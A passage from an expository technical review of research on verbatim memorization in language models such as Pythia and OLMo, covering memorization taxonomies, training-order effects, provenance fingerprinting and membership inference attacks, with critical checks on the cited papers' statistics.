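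The last row, for the 12B model, needs a correction because its percentages don't match the counts printed next to them. Prashanth and colleagues report that recollection rises from 4.49 percent at 70M to 11.34 percent at 12B, where recitation is 84.56 percent and reconstruction is 4.10 percent. The 12B counts give 13.3 percent for recollection, 83.7 percent for recitation and 2.9 percent for reconstruction. In every other row the percentages and counts agree.

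The error affects the results over time. For the 12B model, recollection's share of the list grows from 10.9 percent at 16 percent of training to 13.3 percent at 86 percent of training. After that, the paper reports a sudden increase in reconstruction, from 3.01 to 4.10 percent, and conjectures that the model had a breakthrough with more complex templates. But reconstruction's share calculated from the counts falls from 3.0 to 2.9 percent, and the number of reconstructed sequences grows steadily, by 7,400 to 8,150 in every interval between evaluated checkpoints, including the last.

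This steady rise suggests that the evaluation at each checkpoint covered only the text the model had trained on by then. Otherwise an early checkpoint should already complete most of the number lists in the Pile. Relative to the amount of text seen, reconstruction then rises by only about 10 percent between the first evaluated checkpoint and the end of training. Recitation rises by about 80 percent and recollection more than doubles. (The paper describes total memorization as growing more slowly than linearly, but the counts grow faster than linearly for most of training.)

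Prashanth and colleagues also argue that repeated exposure to common text cannot be the only reason memorization accumulates, because recitation's share falls. But it falls by only half a percentage point, which is weak evidence. Recollection grows nearly fourteenfold with model size, which is much better evidence that something besides the number of copies matters.

### Predicting memorization within each class

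A classification is more useful if memorization depends on different things in different classes. To test this, Prashanth and colleagues trained logistic regressions, which give every feature of a text a weight and convert the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{memorized})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n)}}.$$

Some features compare the text with the rest of the Pile: the number of exact copies, the number of texts with similar meaning or wording, and how common its tokens are. Others describe whether the text follows a template and how far Huffman coding, a standard compression method, can shorten it. The remaining features are the model's perplexities on the prompt, the continuation and the full sequence.

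They compared one regression for all text with a set of three, one per class. They also tested a set of three based on the split that a search found most predictive, which divided the text by compressibility and then by duplicate count. The class-based set was the most accurate and its probabilities were the best calibrated, except on recollection. Its advantage over the searched split is less impressive than it sounds, because the search covered only the quartiles of each feature and may never have included a cut at six copies.

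On recollection candidates the class-based set had low precision: many of the rare texts that it flagged were not memorized. Part of the difficulty is probably that so few of them are. Suppose that a model memorizes one rare text in 500, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. Only about 15 percent of the texts it flags will be memorized. (These rates are invented, but recollected sequences do make up less than 0.2 percent of the 12B model's training sequences.)

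The weights differ between classes in several ways:

| Feature | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable continuation | Memorization more likely | Memorization more likely | Memorization more likely |
| Unpredictable prompt | Memorization more likely | No such association | Memorization more likely |
| More copies | Hardly any effect | Not singled out | Memorization more likely |
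| Rare tokens | Not singled out | Not singled out | Memorization less likely |

The result for prompts is surprising because low perplexity usually goes with memorization. Prashanth and colleagues explain that an unusual prompt often has only one continuation in the training data, while a common opening can have many. In patterned text, however, a predictable prompt is often the start of a familiar template, so the rest is easy to complete.

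The recitation column doesn't show that extra copies stop mattering after the sixth. A logistic regression fits a single slope for each feature, and some memorized texts have thousands of copies, so the regression could miss a real difference between texts with 6 and 60 copies. The researchers also warn that a regression can give a misleading weight to a feature that barely varies, so they ran separate dependency tests.

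### Guess or recall

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for the same classes in the model's attention weights, which show how strongly a head draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. For a 64-token text, each head produces a triangular 64-by-64 table of weights. They combined each layer's heads into one table by taking the maximum or the average at every position, then trained convolutional neural networks to predict a text's class from its stack of tables. These networks, normally used on images, suit the task because a repeated phrase makes the same diagonal stripe wherever it occurs.

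If the classes correspond to different ways of producing text, a network should be able to learn them quickly. The researchers tried 54 classifications on Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B, and ranked the classifications by the F1 score of the worst-identified class, where $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$.

| Classes, besides "not memorized" | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|
| Recitation, reconstruction, recollection | 64.7% |
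| Up to 50 copies, code with more copies, everything else | 72.8% |
| Reconstruction, everything else | 87.7% |
| Guess, Recall | 89.0% |

Fewer classes make the task easier, but that does not account for the whole gap. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the best scheme with two memorized classes still scores 83.6, while the best with three scores 63.7.

In the original scheme, the networks identified recollection less accurately than any other class. According to the error counts of Dentan and colleagues, they correctly classified two thirds of the recollected texts. They misclassified 18 percent as reconstruction, 9 percent as recitation and 6 percent as text that the model had not memorized.

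The winning scheme merges and splits the older classes. "Guess" contains all text that fits the repeating or incrementing templates, plus any text whose continuation overlaps heavily with its own prompt. Overlap counts as heavy if it scores at least 0.5 on either ROUGE-L or ROUGE-3, two standard measures of shared wording. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both parts in the same order, allowing gaps, and ROUGE-3 measures shared runs of three words. "Recall" contains all other memorized text, regardless of how many copies it has.

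A build file from Kubernetes, a program for managing servers, changes class between the two schemes. Each line repeats a long path and changes the last part. The file counts as recollection under the older rules because it has five copies and isn't a strict template, but it counts as a guess under the newer ones. Its attention weights in the lower layers show the same diagonal stripes as those of a numbered drawing command that both schemes treat as patterned. A news passage about an air crash, with 783 copies, moves from recitation under the older rules to recall under the newer ones.

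Most of the improvement seems to come from ignoring the number of copies. A scheme that keeps the old template rule and groups all other memorized text together reaches 87.7 percent, and the overlap rule adds only 1.3 points. The overlap rule is still useful because it catches near-templates, but the evidence for it is weaker than the main comparison suggests.

Dentan and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that memorization after a few exposures may be an illusion. Attention weights show how a trained model produces a text, and two texts may have similar attention weights even if one took two exposures to learn and the other took two thousand. The number of copies may affect learning without affecting retrieval. Eichin and colleagues, for instance, find that training on other data weakens memorization of recited text more than of recollected text. The networks also had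 no access to the feed-forward layers, where the texts might differ.

### Testing a checkpoint from before the text appeared

Because Pythia's training order is known, researchers can use a more direct test than either classification. They can give the usual prompt to a checkpoint from before the model trained on the sequence. If that checkpoint completes the text, the model did not need to train on the sequence to reproduce it. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) used this check on sequences that seemed to be memorized after one occurrence. They attribute every such case they sorted by hand to hidden copies or to text the model could complete anyway.

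One example is a passage of drug names. The prompt ends partway through "tenofovir alafenamide/emtricitabine/bictegravir", and the model continues with the abbreviation "TAF/FTC/BIC" and then the next combination in the list. The exact sequence occurs only once or twice in the training data, but a model that has learned the drugs and their abbreviations from other medical text can assemble it.

Huang and colleagues don't give step numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Prashanth and colleagues list as recollection a piece of code from a program for LED lights that appears twice in the training data. In it, the function `mode_custom_5` returns `customModes[5]`, `mode_custom_6` returns `customModes[6]`, and so on. Suppose the two copies are in batches 30,273 and 87,890. The right checkpoint is the one at step 30,000, before the first copy. The checkpoint at step 87,000 comes before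 the second copy, but by then the model has already trained on the first.

If the model at step 30,000 gets all 32 tokens right, the code does not belong under recollection. Suppose instead that the models at steps 30,000 and 31,000 each get 12 right and the finished model gets all 32. The first copy made no visible difference on its own. The later success could come from the second copy, from similar code elsewhere, or from the model's general improvement at programming. To narrow this down, the researcher can change the names throughout, for example from `mode_custom_5` to `mode_spare_5`, and test the finished model again. If it also completes the altered version, it is following the pattern.

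A pass on the check is more informative than a failure. Early checkpoints are less capable overall, so failing at step 30,000 does not show that the model later needed to see the exact text. A pass is also ambiguous, because the model may already have trained on slightly different versions of the text and learned the wording from those. Whether it learned the wording from other documents or produced it without having seen it could be decisive in a privacy or copyright case.

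Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute for models without early checkpoints. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a continuation $s$ after a prompt $p$ is

$$P(s\mid p)=\frac{P(p\mid s)}{P(p)}\,P(s).$$

The probability $P(s\mid p)$ that a model continues a prompt $p$ with the text $s$ can be high because $s$ is closely tied to $p$, or because $s$ is common everywhere. For example, a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that is the usual placeholder name. The proposed test estimates $P(s)$, the probability of $s$ regardless of prompt, by averaging its probability after many prompts drawn at random from the training data. A text counts as memorized only if $P(s\mid p)$ is high and much larger than $P(s)$.

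For the largest LLaMA and OPT models the researchers tested, between 55 and 90 percent of the training sequences that would normally count as memorized failed this test. About 40 percent of a benchmark set, in which every sequence occurs only once in the training data, also failed. To validate their score, the researchers retrained a small model without each of 50 chosen passages, and the score had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of removing the passage. That is encouraging for a test that requires no retraining, but 50 passages ending in names of people, places and things are a narrow sample. A common sequence is also not necessarily one that a model could predict without training on it. A slogan that appears on millions of web pages after all sorts of text could fail the test even if the model has memorized it.

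### Where the sorting goes wrong

The recollection category contains every reproduced sequence that the other rules don't classify, so it includes any copies or patterns those rules miss. This makes memorization from few exposures look more common than it is.

Exact matching misses copies that differ by a single token. The court passage that opens this section quotes a standard definition of when a state decision is "contrary to" federal law. Federal courts quote that definition in a great many cases, with different citations and punctuation around it. The passage's exact-match count is five, one below the threshold for recitation, but the model must have trained on far more versions. Prashanth and colleagues noticed that much of the recollected prose was legal or religious. They suggest that the model learns the small differences between versions of a text, such as translations of the same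 verse.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much near-copies contribute to memorization. They inserted artificial 100-token sequences into books, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books, and tested how well the model's loss separated these sequences from similar ones it had not seen. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one copy scored 0.59 and ten exact copies scored 0.90. One original plus nine versions with four tokens replaced in each scored 0.87, so the near-copies produced about 90 percent of the increase that exact copies did. With 32 tokens replaced in each version, the score was still 0.68.

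Near-copies are common in the Pile. Shilov and colleagues sampled 2,000 sequences with between 32 and 1,024 exact copies and found that almost 30 percent also had a version with at most four tokens changed. For 10 percent, such versions outnumbered the exact copies. Both figures are minimums because the search covered only duplicated text. But every sequence in the sample would count as recitation. The number needed for the taxonomy is how many recollected sequences have dozens of near-copies, and no one has measured it.

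Prashanth and colleagues found that, among recollection candidates, texts with more close variants were no more likely to be memorized, and were sometimes less likely. This is some evidence against a large effect. They found variants by comparing numerical summaries of 64-token passages and then checking the wording. Summarizing every overlapping passage in the training data would have required about 290 billion summaries, so they probably compared only one passage per training sequence. If so, they would have missed most variants, and the result would be little evidence either way.

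The pattern rules are also narrow. A human reader would recognize the LED code as a template, along with several other examples classified as recollection. One of these is a project file in which each image has a 24-character identifier almost identical to the previous one, so the model can copy most of it from the prompt. Dentan and colleagues' overlap rule should catch many such cases, but not the drug names, because their continuation follows from medical knowledge and shares little wording with the prompt.

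Prashanth and colleagues found that, in all three classes, Pythia memorizes a larger share of code than of ordinary prose at every model size and stage of training. Some of the memorized code is boilerplate, such as a list of standard Java methods that has 18,963 copies. Much of the rest is rare as an exact string but built from standard parts. Leaving out code, as Eichin and colleagues did, is sensible for studying how models learn prose, but privacy researchers need to include it because people accidentally publish passwords and access keys in source files.

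## Testing whether it matters when a sequence was seen

The number of copies of a text and the regularity of its pattern affect whether a model memorizes it. The step at which the model trains on the text, which is set by random shuffling, could matter as well. If a Pythia model trains on a text at step 2,000, another 141,000 updates can overwrite what it learned, compared with only 1,000 if it trains on the text at step 142,000. If this makes a large difference, developers could protect sensitive text by moving it to a different point in training, but researchers disagree about whether and where to move it. In the paper that introduced Pythia, Biderman and colleagues concluded that moving it would not help. Lesci and colleagues recommend the beginning of training, and Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, tentatively recommend the middle.

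### The Poisson test

Biderman and colleagues had expected models to memorize later text more. They thought a transformer adds new information to its internal representation and then gradually integrates it, so the most recent text would be the least integrated. To test this, they divided the training data into consecutive groups of 512 sequences and counted how many in each group the 12B model could reproduce at the end of training. Other group sizes gave similar results.

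They compared the counts with a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the average number of events per interval is $\lambda$, the probability of seeing exactly $n$ is

$$P(N=n)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{n}}{n!}.$$

Here an interval is a group of 512 sequences and an event is a memorized sequence. At a memorization rate of 1.62 percent, $\lambda$ is about 8.3 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8.3}$, or 2.9, so most groups should contain between 3 and 14 memorized sequences.

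Biderman and colleagues checked the fit with a quantile-quantile plot, which sorts the observed counts from smallest to largest and plots each one against the value a Poisson distribution would give at the same rank. If the points follow the diagonal, the two distributions match. The match was extremely good for both the standard and the deduplicated 12B model, and the researchers concluded that training order has little effect on memorization.

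The plot is a weak test for a trend, however, because sorting the counts discards their order. A trend can show up only indirectly, by making the counts more spread out than a constant rate would. If the rate rose steadily from 10 percent below average at the start of training to 10 percent above it at the end, the standard deviation of the counts would be 2.92 instead of the 2.88 expected from a constant rate, too small a difference to see on the plot. If the rate doubled during training, the standard deviation would be about 3.3, and the points would visibly leave the diagonal. The result therefore rules out a large effect of position on extractable text, but not a moderate one.

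Directly comparing the two halves of training would be far more sensitive. Each half should contain about 1,185,000 memorized sequences, and chance alone would rarely make the halves differ by more than 0.3 percent.

### Estimating what training on a text changed

Lesci and colleagues define counterfactual memorization as how much better a model predicts a text than it would have without training on it. They argue that extractability is a special case that assumes the model could not have produced the text without that training. This assumption is reasonable for long, complex text but not for short or simple text.

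Nobody can observe how a model would have turned out without one particular text. One solution is to train many models, some with the text and some without, but this is expensive and describes the average result of a training recipe, not a specific model such as Pythia 12B. Influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing a text without retraining, depend on mathematical conditions that language models do not meet. Lesci and colleagues instead estimate the average effect for a whole batch:

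$$\tau_{g,c}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Y_c^{\text{with}}(x_i)-Y_c^{\text{without}}(x_i)\right).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the texts the model trains on at step $g$. $Y_c^{\text{with}}(x_i)$ is the log-likelihood of a text at the later checkpoint $c$, and $Y_c^{\text{without}}(x_i)$ is what it would have been if the model had never trained on that text. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens, so a higher value means a better prediction.

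The checkpoints supply the first term. To estimate the missing term, Lesci and colleagues use difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics that compares changes over time in two groups. The second group here is held-out text, which the model never trains on. The method needs two assumptions:

- **Parallel trends:** without training on the batch, its average log-likelihood would have changed by as much as that of the held-out text.
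- **No anticipation:** training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

By the no-anticipation assumption, the batch's log-likelihood at the checkpoint just before step $g$ is what it would have been in a world without that training. By the parallel-trends assumption, it would then have changed as the held-out text did. The missing term is therefore the batch's earlier value plus the change in the held-out text. Subtracting this from the observed value gives

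$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\left(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\right)-\left(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\right),$$

where $\bar Y(g)$ is the average over the sampled texts from the batch and $\bar Y(\infty)$ is the average over the held-out texts.

An example with invented numbers shows why both subtractions are necessary:

| Average log-likelihood per token | Before step $g$ | At checkpoint $c$ | Change |
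|---|---|---|---|
| Trained batch | −2.50 | −2.35 | +0.15 |
| Held-out text | −2.60 | −2.50 | +0.10 |
| Estimated effect of training on the batch | | | +0.05 |

Between the two checkpoints, the model became better at predicting all text, which accounts for 0.10 of the batch's improvement. The remaining 0.05 means each true token became about 5 percent more probable. If the researchers had compared only the final values, −2.35 and −2.50, they would have estimated an effect of 0.15, three times too large, because the batch was easier to predict from the start.

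Difference-in-differences still works if the training and held-out text differ in difficulty by a constant amount, but not if their trends differ. This matters for Pythia because the held-out text comes from the Pile's original validation set, which EleutherAI did not deduplicate, so it may differ in difficulty from the deduplicated training data.

Repeated text is the main threat to parallel trends. If another copy of a passage appears after step $g$, the model's predictions of that passage improve for a reason that does not apply to the held-out text, and the estimate for step $g$ is too high. Lesci and colleagues therefore used the deduplicated models and ended their main analysis at step 95,000, where they place the end of the first pass. If the loader mixed the two passes, some repeats would fall within the period they studied. Overlap between the held-out and training text would make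 the estimate too low, because training would also improve the model's predictions of the held-out text.

### Memorization profiles

Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated all the text between consecutive checkpoints as one group. They sampled 100 sequences from each group, ten from each of ten batches, for 14,300 in total. They added 2,000 held-out sequences and measured the log-likelihood of every sequence at every checkpoint. The model's memorization profile is the resulting table of effects, with one row for each group and one column for each checkpoint.

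The effect of training on a group of texts, measured at the first checkpoint afterward, was larger early in the run than late. It followed the learning rate, which rises during a short warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve. A higher learning rate produces larger updates, so each text has a stronger immediate effect on the model.

The effect of training on a sequence then faded. It was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the 70M model showed no lasting effect. Averaged over groups, the effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model trained on the text. By step 95,000, the effect for many groups was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and the groups seen most recently had the largest effects. With only 100 sequences per group, a non-significant estimate does not show that the model has forgotten everything.

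Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains the fading too. In their account, text seen early in training gets a large boost, but the large updates that follow overwrite most of it. Text seen late gets a smaller boost that lasts, because the updates after it are small. This is plausible but untested. Every Pythia run follows the same kind of schedule, in which the learning rate and the number of remaining updates both fall as training goes on, so observing finished runs cannot separate their effects.

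The profiles were similar across sizes. The 410M model's profile predicted the 12B model's well, while the profiles of the 70M and 160M models predicted it less well. Lesci and colleagues left out the 2.8B model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the recorded data order.

### When text becomes reproducible in OLMo

Leybzon and Kervadec studied OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They took the first 64 tokens of about 1.2 million of its training documents and ran the usual 32-token test at 112 checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart. The final model reproduced 26,423 of the sequences, or 2.19 percent. Half of these had already been reproducible at some checkpoint within the first 6 percent of training.

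Many sequences went in and out of memory. Most had between 15 and 20 separate periods during which the model could reproduce them, and only 1,127 were reproducible at every checkpoint after the start. Sequences memorized early were the most stable. Of the 3,096 that the model could reproduce at step 5,000, nearly half stayed reproducible throughout the last 80 percent of training, and only 6 percent were no longer reproducible at the end. For sequences reproducible at later checkpoints, the share that stayed reproducible throughout fell to about 20 percent. Leybzon and Kervadec call the early sequences crystallized and recommend placing sensitive text in the middle of training, when the number of memorized sequences grows most slowly.

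This recommendation does not follow from the data, which do not show when OLMo trained on each text. At step 5,000, the model had completed only about 1 percent of one pass over its training data. If the documents were shuffled, nearly all of the 1.2 million sampled sequences were still to come. The 3,096 sequences it could already reproduce must then be mostly text that had other copies or that the model could predict without having trained on it. Such text would remain reproducible wherever it appeared in the training order.

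The apparent burst of memorization at the end of training is also misleading, because Leybzon and Kervadec selected sequences that the final model could reproduce, which guarantees a jump at the final checkpoint. That checkpoint gained 4,177 sequences over the previous one, against an average gain of 87 in the last four fifths of training. When they instead selected by a checkpoint three quarters of the way through, the jump moved to that checkpoint, where 4,722 sequences appeared, and 4,538 disappeared at the next one.

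The strict test may explain some of these changes in which sequences count as memorized, especially since they ran the models at 16-bit precision. They object that some failed outputs were completely different from the original text, but a single early error can cause that under greedy decoding.

Leybzon and Kervadec repeated the study on Pythia 6.9B, using about 1 million sequences and 144 checkpoints, and found the same trends, but weaker. They could have used Pythia's known training order to compare each sequence's position with its memorization, but they used it only to spread their sample evenly and then repeated the OLMo analyses. The replication also can't rule out an effect of the learning rate. They present it as a check on this because they say Pythia has no warm-up or decay, but it has both, as Lesci and colleagues and van der Wal and colleagues state. Leybzon and Kervadec say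 that their results do not prove causation and that randomized experiments are necessary.

### Training order as a fingerprint

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence of an order effect, although its purpose was to give developers a way to prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. A palimpsest is a parchment that still shows traces of older writing beneath the new. Similarly, later training text partly covers the effect of earlier text, so a model should on average give slightly higher likelihood to text from later in its training.

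The test draws a random sample of training sequences, obtains the suspect model's log-likelihood for each, and calculates the rank correlation between likelihood and training position. Because the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model has no reason to favour later text. The correlation should then be zero apart from chance, whatever the texts contain. For a correlation $\rho$ over $n$ texts, the test statistic is

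$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 over 1,000 texts gives $t = 0.3$, which is indistinguishable from chance. The same correlation over a million texts gives $t = 10$, which an unrelated model would reach with a probability of about $10^{-23}$.

Texts differ greatly in difficulty, which adds noise to the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduced this noise by subtracting the log-likelihood that an independent reference model assigns to the same text. For a Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile, a good reference is its counterpart trained on the standard Pile in a different order. Subtracting the reference's log-likelihood reduced the number of queries they needed about tenfold.

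Researchers looked for traces of the original training order in more than 40 models that others had made by further training Pythia or OLMo models. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$. OLMo-7B still showed traces of the order of its first pass after training on another 544 billion tokens. Generated text can also reveal the order. When Pythia 6.9B (deduplicated) wrote millions of tokens at step 100,000, its output shared more eight-token phrases with recent batches than with older ones. This correlation with recency weakened as training continued and was no longer significant at the final step.

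The test also helps settle whether one of the Pythia models is mislabelled. The model labelled "2.8b-deduped" correlates with the order of the standard Pile, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. This is much stronger evidence that the label is wrong than the weight comparisons provide, and researchers should not use the model with the deduplicated training record.

Kuditipudi and colleagues measure a correlation, but it has a causal basis because random shuffling leaves position as the only systematic difference between early and late text. They do not measure whether the model can reproduce the texts, and they do not separate the effect of recency from that of the learning rate.

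### Why identifying a single training text is so hard

If training leaves a measurable trace, it might be possible to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference. The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the text and classifies it as training data if the loss is low. Researchers usually summarize performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random training text gets a better score than a random unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

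In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested these attacks on models with 160M to 12B parameters trained on the Pile, and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this to the large dataset, the small number of passes over it, and the unclear boundary between seen and unseen text, since a document that wasn't in the training data may still share much of its wording with it.

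These failures are compatible with the fingerprint test's success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training on a text raises its average log-likelihood per token by 0.05, and that this average varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.7. The AUC is then only 0.52, because differences in difficulty between texts almost completely hide the effect. But if a researcher compares the averages of 10,000 seen and 10,000 unseen texts, the standard error of the difference is 0.01, so an effect of 0.05 is easy to detect. The researcher can therefore be sure that the model trained on the group, even though the score of any one text gives almost no evidence of whether the model trained on it.

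In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Pythia's training order to build a cleaner benchmark. They tested the checkpoint at step 97,000 on text from before and after that step. Since the order is random, the two sets should differ only in whether the model has trained on them. To check this, they trained classifiers on the text alone, which had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks on five Pythia sizes from 70M to 2.8B had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. However, the standard error was 0.013, so the benchmark could not reliably detect a true AUC of 0.52.

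The benchmark may also have a serious flaw. Wang and colleagues used the deduplicated data, and Lesci and colleagues place the end of the first pass at step 95,000, before the dividing line. If that is right, all the "unseen" text comes from documents the model had already trained on, although cut into different sequences. Even if the pass ended at about step 98,700, as the token count suggests, only the text from the first 1,700 steps after the dividing line would be new. Unless Wang and colleagues sampled only from that stretch, the attacks had little chance of succeeding. Their result for the 2.8B model would be uninformative in any case if that model had trained on the standard Pile. A dividing line well inside the first pass, or a standard model other than 2.8B, would avoid these problems.

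Attacks sometimes appear to work because the seen and unseen texts differ in other ways. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) compares the loss attack on Pythia 2.8B with a "blind" method that doesn't use the model:

| Source of the text | Blind method, AUC | Loss attack, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.68 |
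| GitHub | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hacker News | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Web pages | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PubMed Central | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The high AUC for GitHub mostly reflects differences between the two sets of files. Some of the signal may still be real, because under a strict limit on false alarms the loss attack identified 37 percent of the GitHub training texts and the blind method identified none. This would fit the finding that Pythia memorizes more code than prose.

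Stronger attacks correct for how hard each text is to predict. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model behaves more like. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) scaled LiRA to models of up to 1 billion parameters, with reference models trained on over 20 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such attacks can succeed, but did not run LiRA on their benchmark because it required too much compute. The poor results on Pythia therefore show the limits of attacks that use little compute, but don't show that single texts leave no trace.

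### Reconciling the results

In *Position* (2026), Biderman, who also led the Pythia work, Khan and colleagues now accept that order matters, writing that better methods have confirmed the original hypothesis that models memorize later text more. This is true of likelihood, which Lesci and colleagues and Kuditipudi and colleagues measured. But neither group showed that training order changes how many sequences a model can reproduce word for word, which is what the Poisson test examined.

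A text's likelihood can change without affecting whether it can be extracted. If a model gives ordinary text an average log-likelihood of −2.5 per token, a particular 32-token continuation has a probability of about $10^{-35}$. An improvement of 0.05 per token makes the continuation five times as probable, but still far too unlikely to be extracted. An improvement this small makes a text extractable only if the model could already almost reproduce it. Lesci and colleagues saw the same problem when they repeated their analysis with other measures. In the 410M model, log-likelihood and the average rank of the true token showed the immediate effect of training, but token accuracy mostly did not.

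Duplication may explain the rest, though nobody has established this. Most sequences on the extractable list have many copies, and a text with many copies has no single position in training. Suppose a text has six copies at random places and the Poisson test counts the one in the first batch. On average, the last of the other five comes five sixths of the way through training. For a text with 175 copies, the last one comes on average about 800 steps before the end. Wherever the counted copy is, the model has seen the text recently, so the counts would be nearly even across training even if recency has a real effect.

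The good fit for the deduplicated model is consistent with this explanation because EleutherAI removed only near-identical documents. About 84 percent of the sequences that the deduplicated 12B model memorized still have at least six copies. Results from Eichin and colleagues are also consistent with it. At step 10,000, Pythia-1B already correctly predicted more than 80 percent of the tokens in the sequences it eventually memorized. If their sample was spread evenly over training, the model had not yet reached the recorded position of about 93 percent of those sequences, so it must have learned much of the text from copies, similar passages or general patterns.

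Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the count separately for recitation and recollection. If duplication hides the effect, recited sequences should be evenly spread and recollected ones should become more frequent towards the end of training. The deduplicated 12B model has about 250,000 recollected sequences, an average of 25,000 in each tenth of training. Chance variation would be about 160 per tenth, so a difference of 3 percent would be detectable. An even spread would count against the explanation but not rule it out, because unrecognized near-copies and the second pass over the data would also flatten the trend.

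For now, developers have little reason to expect that moving a text to another point in training will stop a model from reproducing it. Moving one copy will hardly matter if the training data contains many others. For a text that appears only once, the average effect on likelihood is small, but the average is a poor guide to the rare texts that a model nearly reproduces, and in insertion experiments later checkpoints memorize new text more readily. Given this evidence, placing sensitive text early is a sensible precaution, and it also gives developers more time to notice a problem.

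### Runs with other data orders

The best test would train several models on the same text in different orders. The PolyPythias runs come close, with ten data orders for each of five small model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was largely stable across these runs, but they did not use them to study memorization, which they suggested for future work.

A researcher could take a passage with few copies in the training data, find its position in the training order of each of the ten 410M runs, and compare its log-likelihood at the end of each run. The passage's difficulty would largely cancel out because the text is the same in every run. Each run also leaves out about a tenth of the standard Pile. If the omitted part differs between runs, a typical passage is missing from about one run in ten, which gives a direct estimate of how a model performs on the passage without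 training on it. Ten runs are too few to measure the effect for a single passage, but averaging over thousands of passages would give a precise result.

The same passage has different text before it in each run, so the researcher has to match passages instead of sequence numbers. The 410M runs with seeds 3 and 4 were unstable and had sudden jumps in loss, so the researcher should repeat the analysis without them. The largest limitation is that PolyPythias stops at 410M parameters, while Lesci and colleagues found that memorization lasts longer in larger models. All ten runs also use the same learning-rate schedule, so comparing them could measure the effect of position but not show whether it comes from recency or from the learning rate.

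## Predicting memorization from small models and early checkpoints

A developer about to train a large model may want to know in advance whether it will reproduce certain texts, such as documents with personal details. Finding out after training is expensive, because the developer may have to discard the model. In a 2023 study of extractable sequences, Biderman and colleagues posed this problem and used Pythia to test two cheaper sources of evidence: smaller models trained on the same data, and early checkpoints of the large model.

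The developer could also remove the texts before training, but automatic filters miss some personal details. Other texts, such as copyrighted books, may be worth learning from even if the model should never recite them.

A missed case is worse than a false alarm because the developer pays for the full run and gets a model that may leak the text. After a false alarm, the developer only abandons a cheap model that could have become the final one with more training. Biderman and colleagues therefore cared mainly about recall and were willing to accept low precision.

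### Precision, recall and cost

A researcher runs the 32-token test on a small model or an early checkpoint and predicts that the finished 12B model will reproduce the same sequences. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the 12B model's memorized sequences that the small model or early checkpoint also reproduces.

To compare costs, Biderman and colleagues used a standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in training,

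$$C = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

For 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives about $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Fully training a 1.4B model uses the same number of tokens, so it takes 1.4/12 as much compute, or 12 percent. Training the 12B model on the first 23 million of its 146 million sequences takes 16 percent of the full run's compute. The table orders both kinds of predictor by compute. The precision and recall figures come from Biderman and colleagues, and the compute shares follow from the formula.

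| Predictor of the finished 12B model | Share of full training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, fully trained | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160M, fully trained | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410M, fully trained | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1B, fully trained | 8.3% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B, fully trained | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8B, fully trained | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
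| 12B after 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 12B after 65 million | 44% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 6.9B, fully trained | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B after 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B after 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B after 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Suppose the finished 12B model memorizes 1,000 sequences from some part of the training data. The checkpoint at 23 million sequences already reproduces 500 of them. It also reproduces about 45 sequences that the finished model does not, since a precision of 0.918 means that 500 of about 545 predictions are correct.

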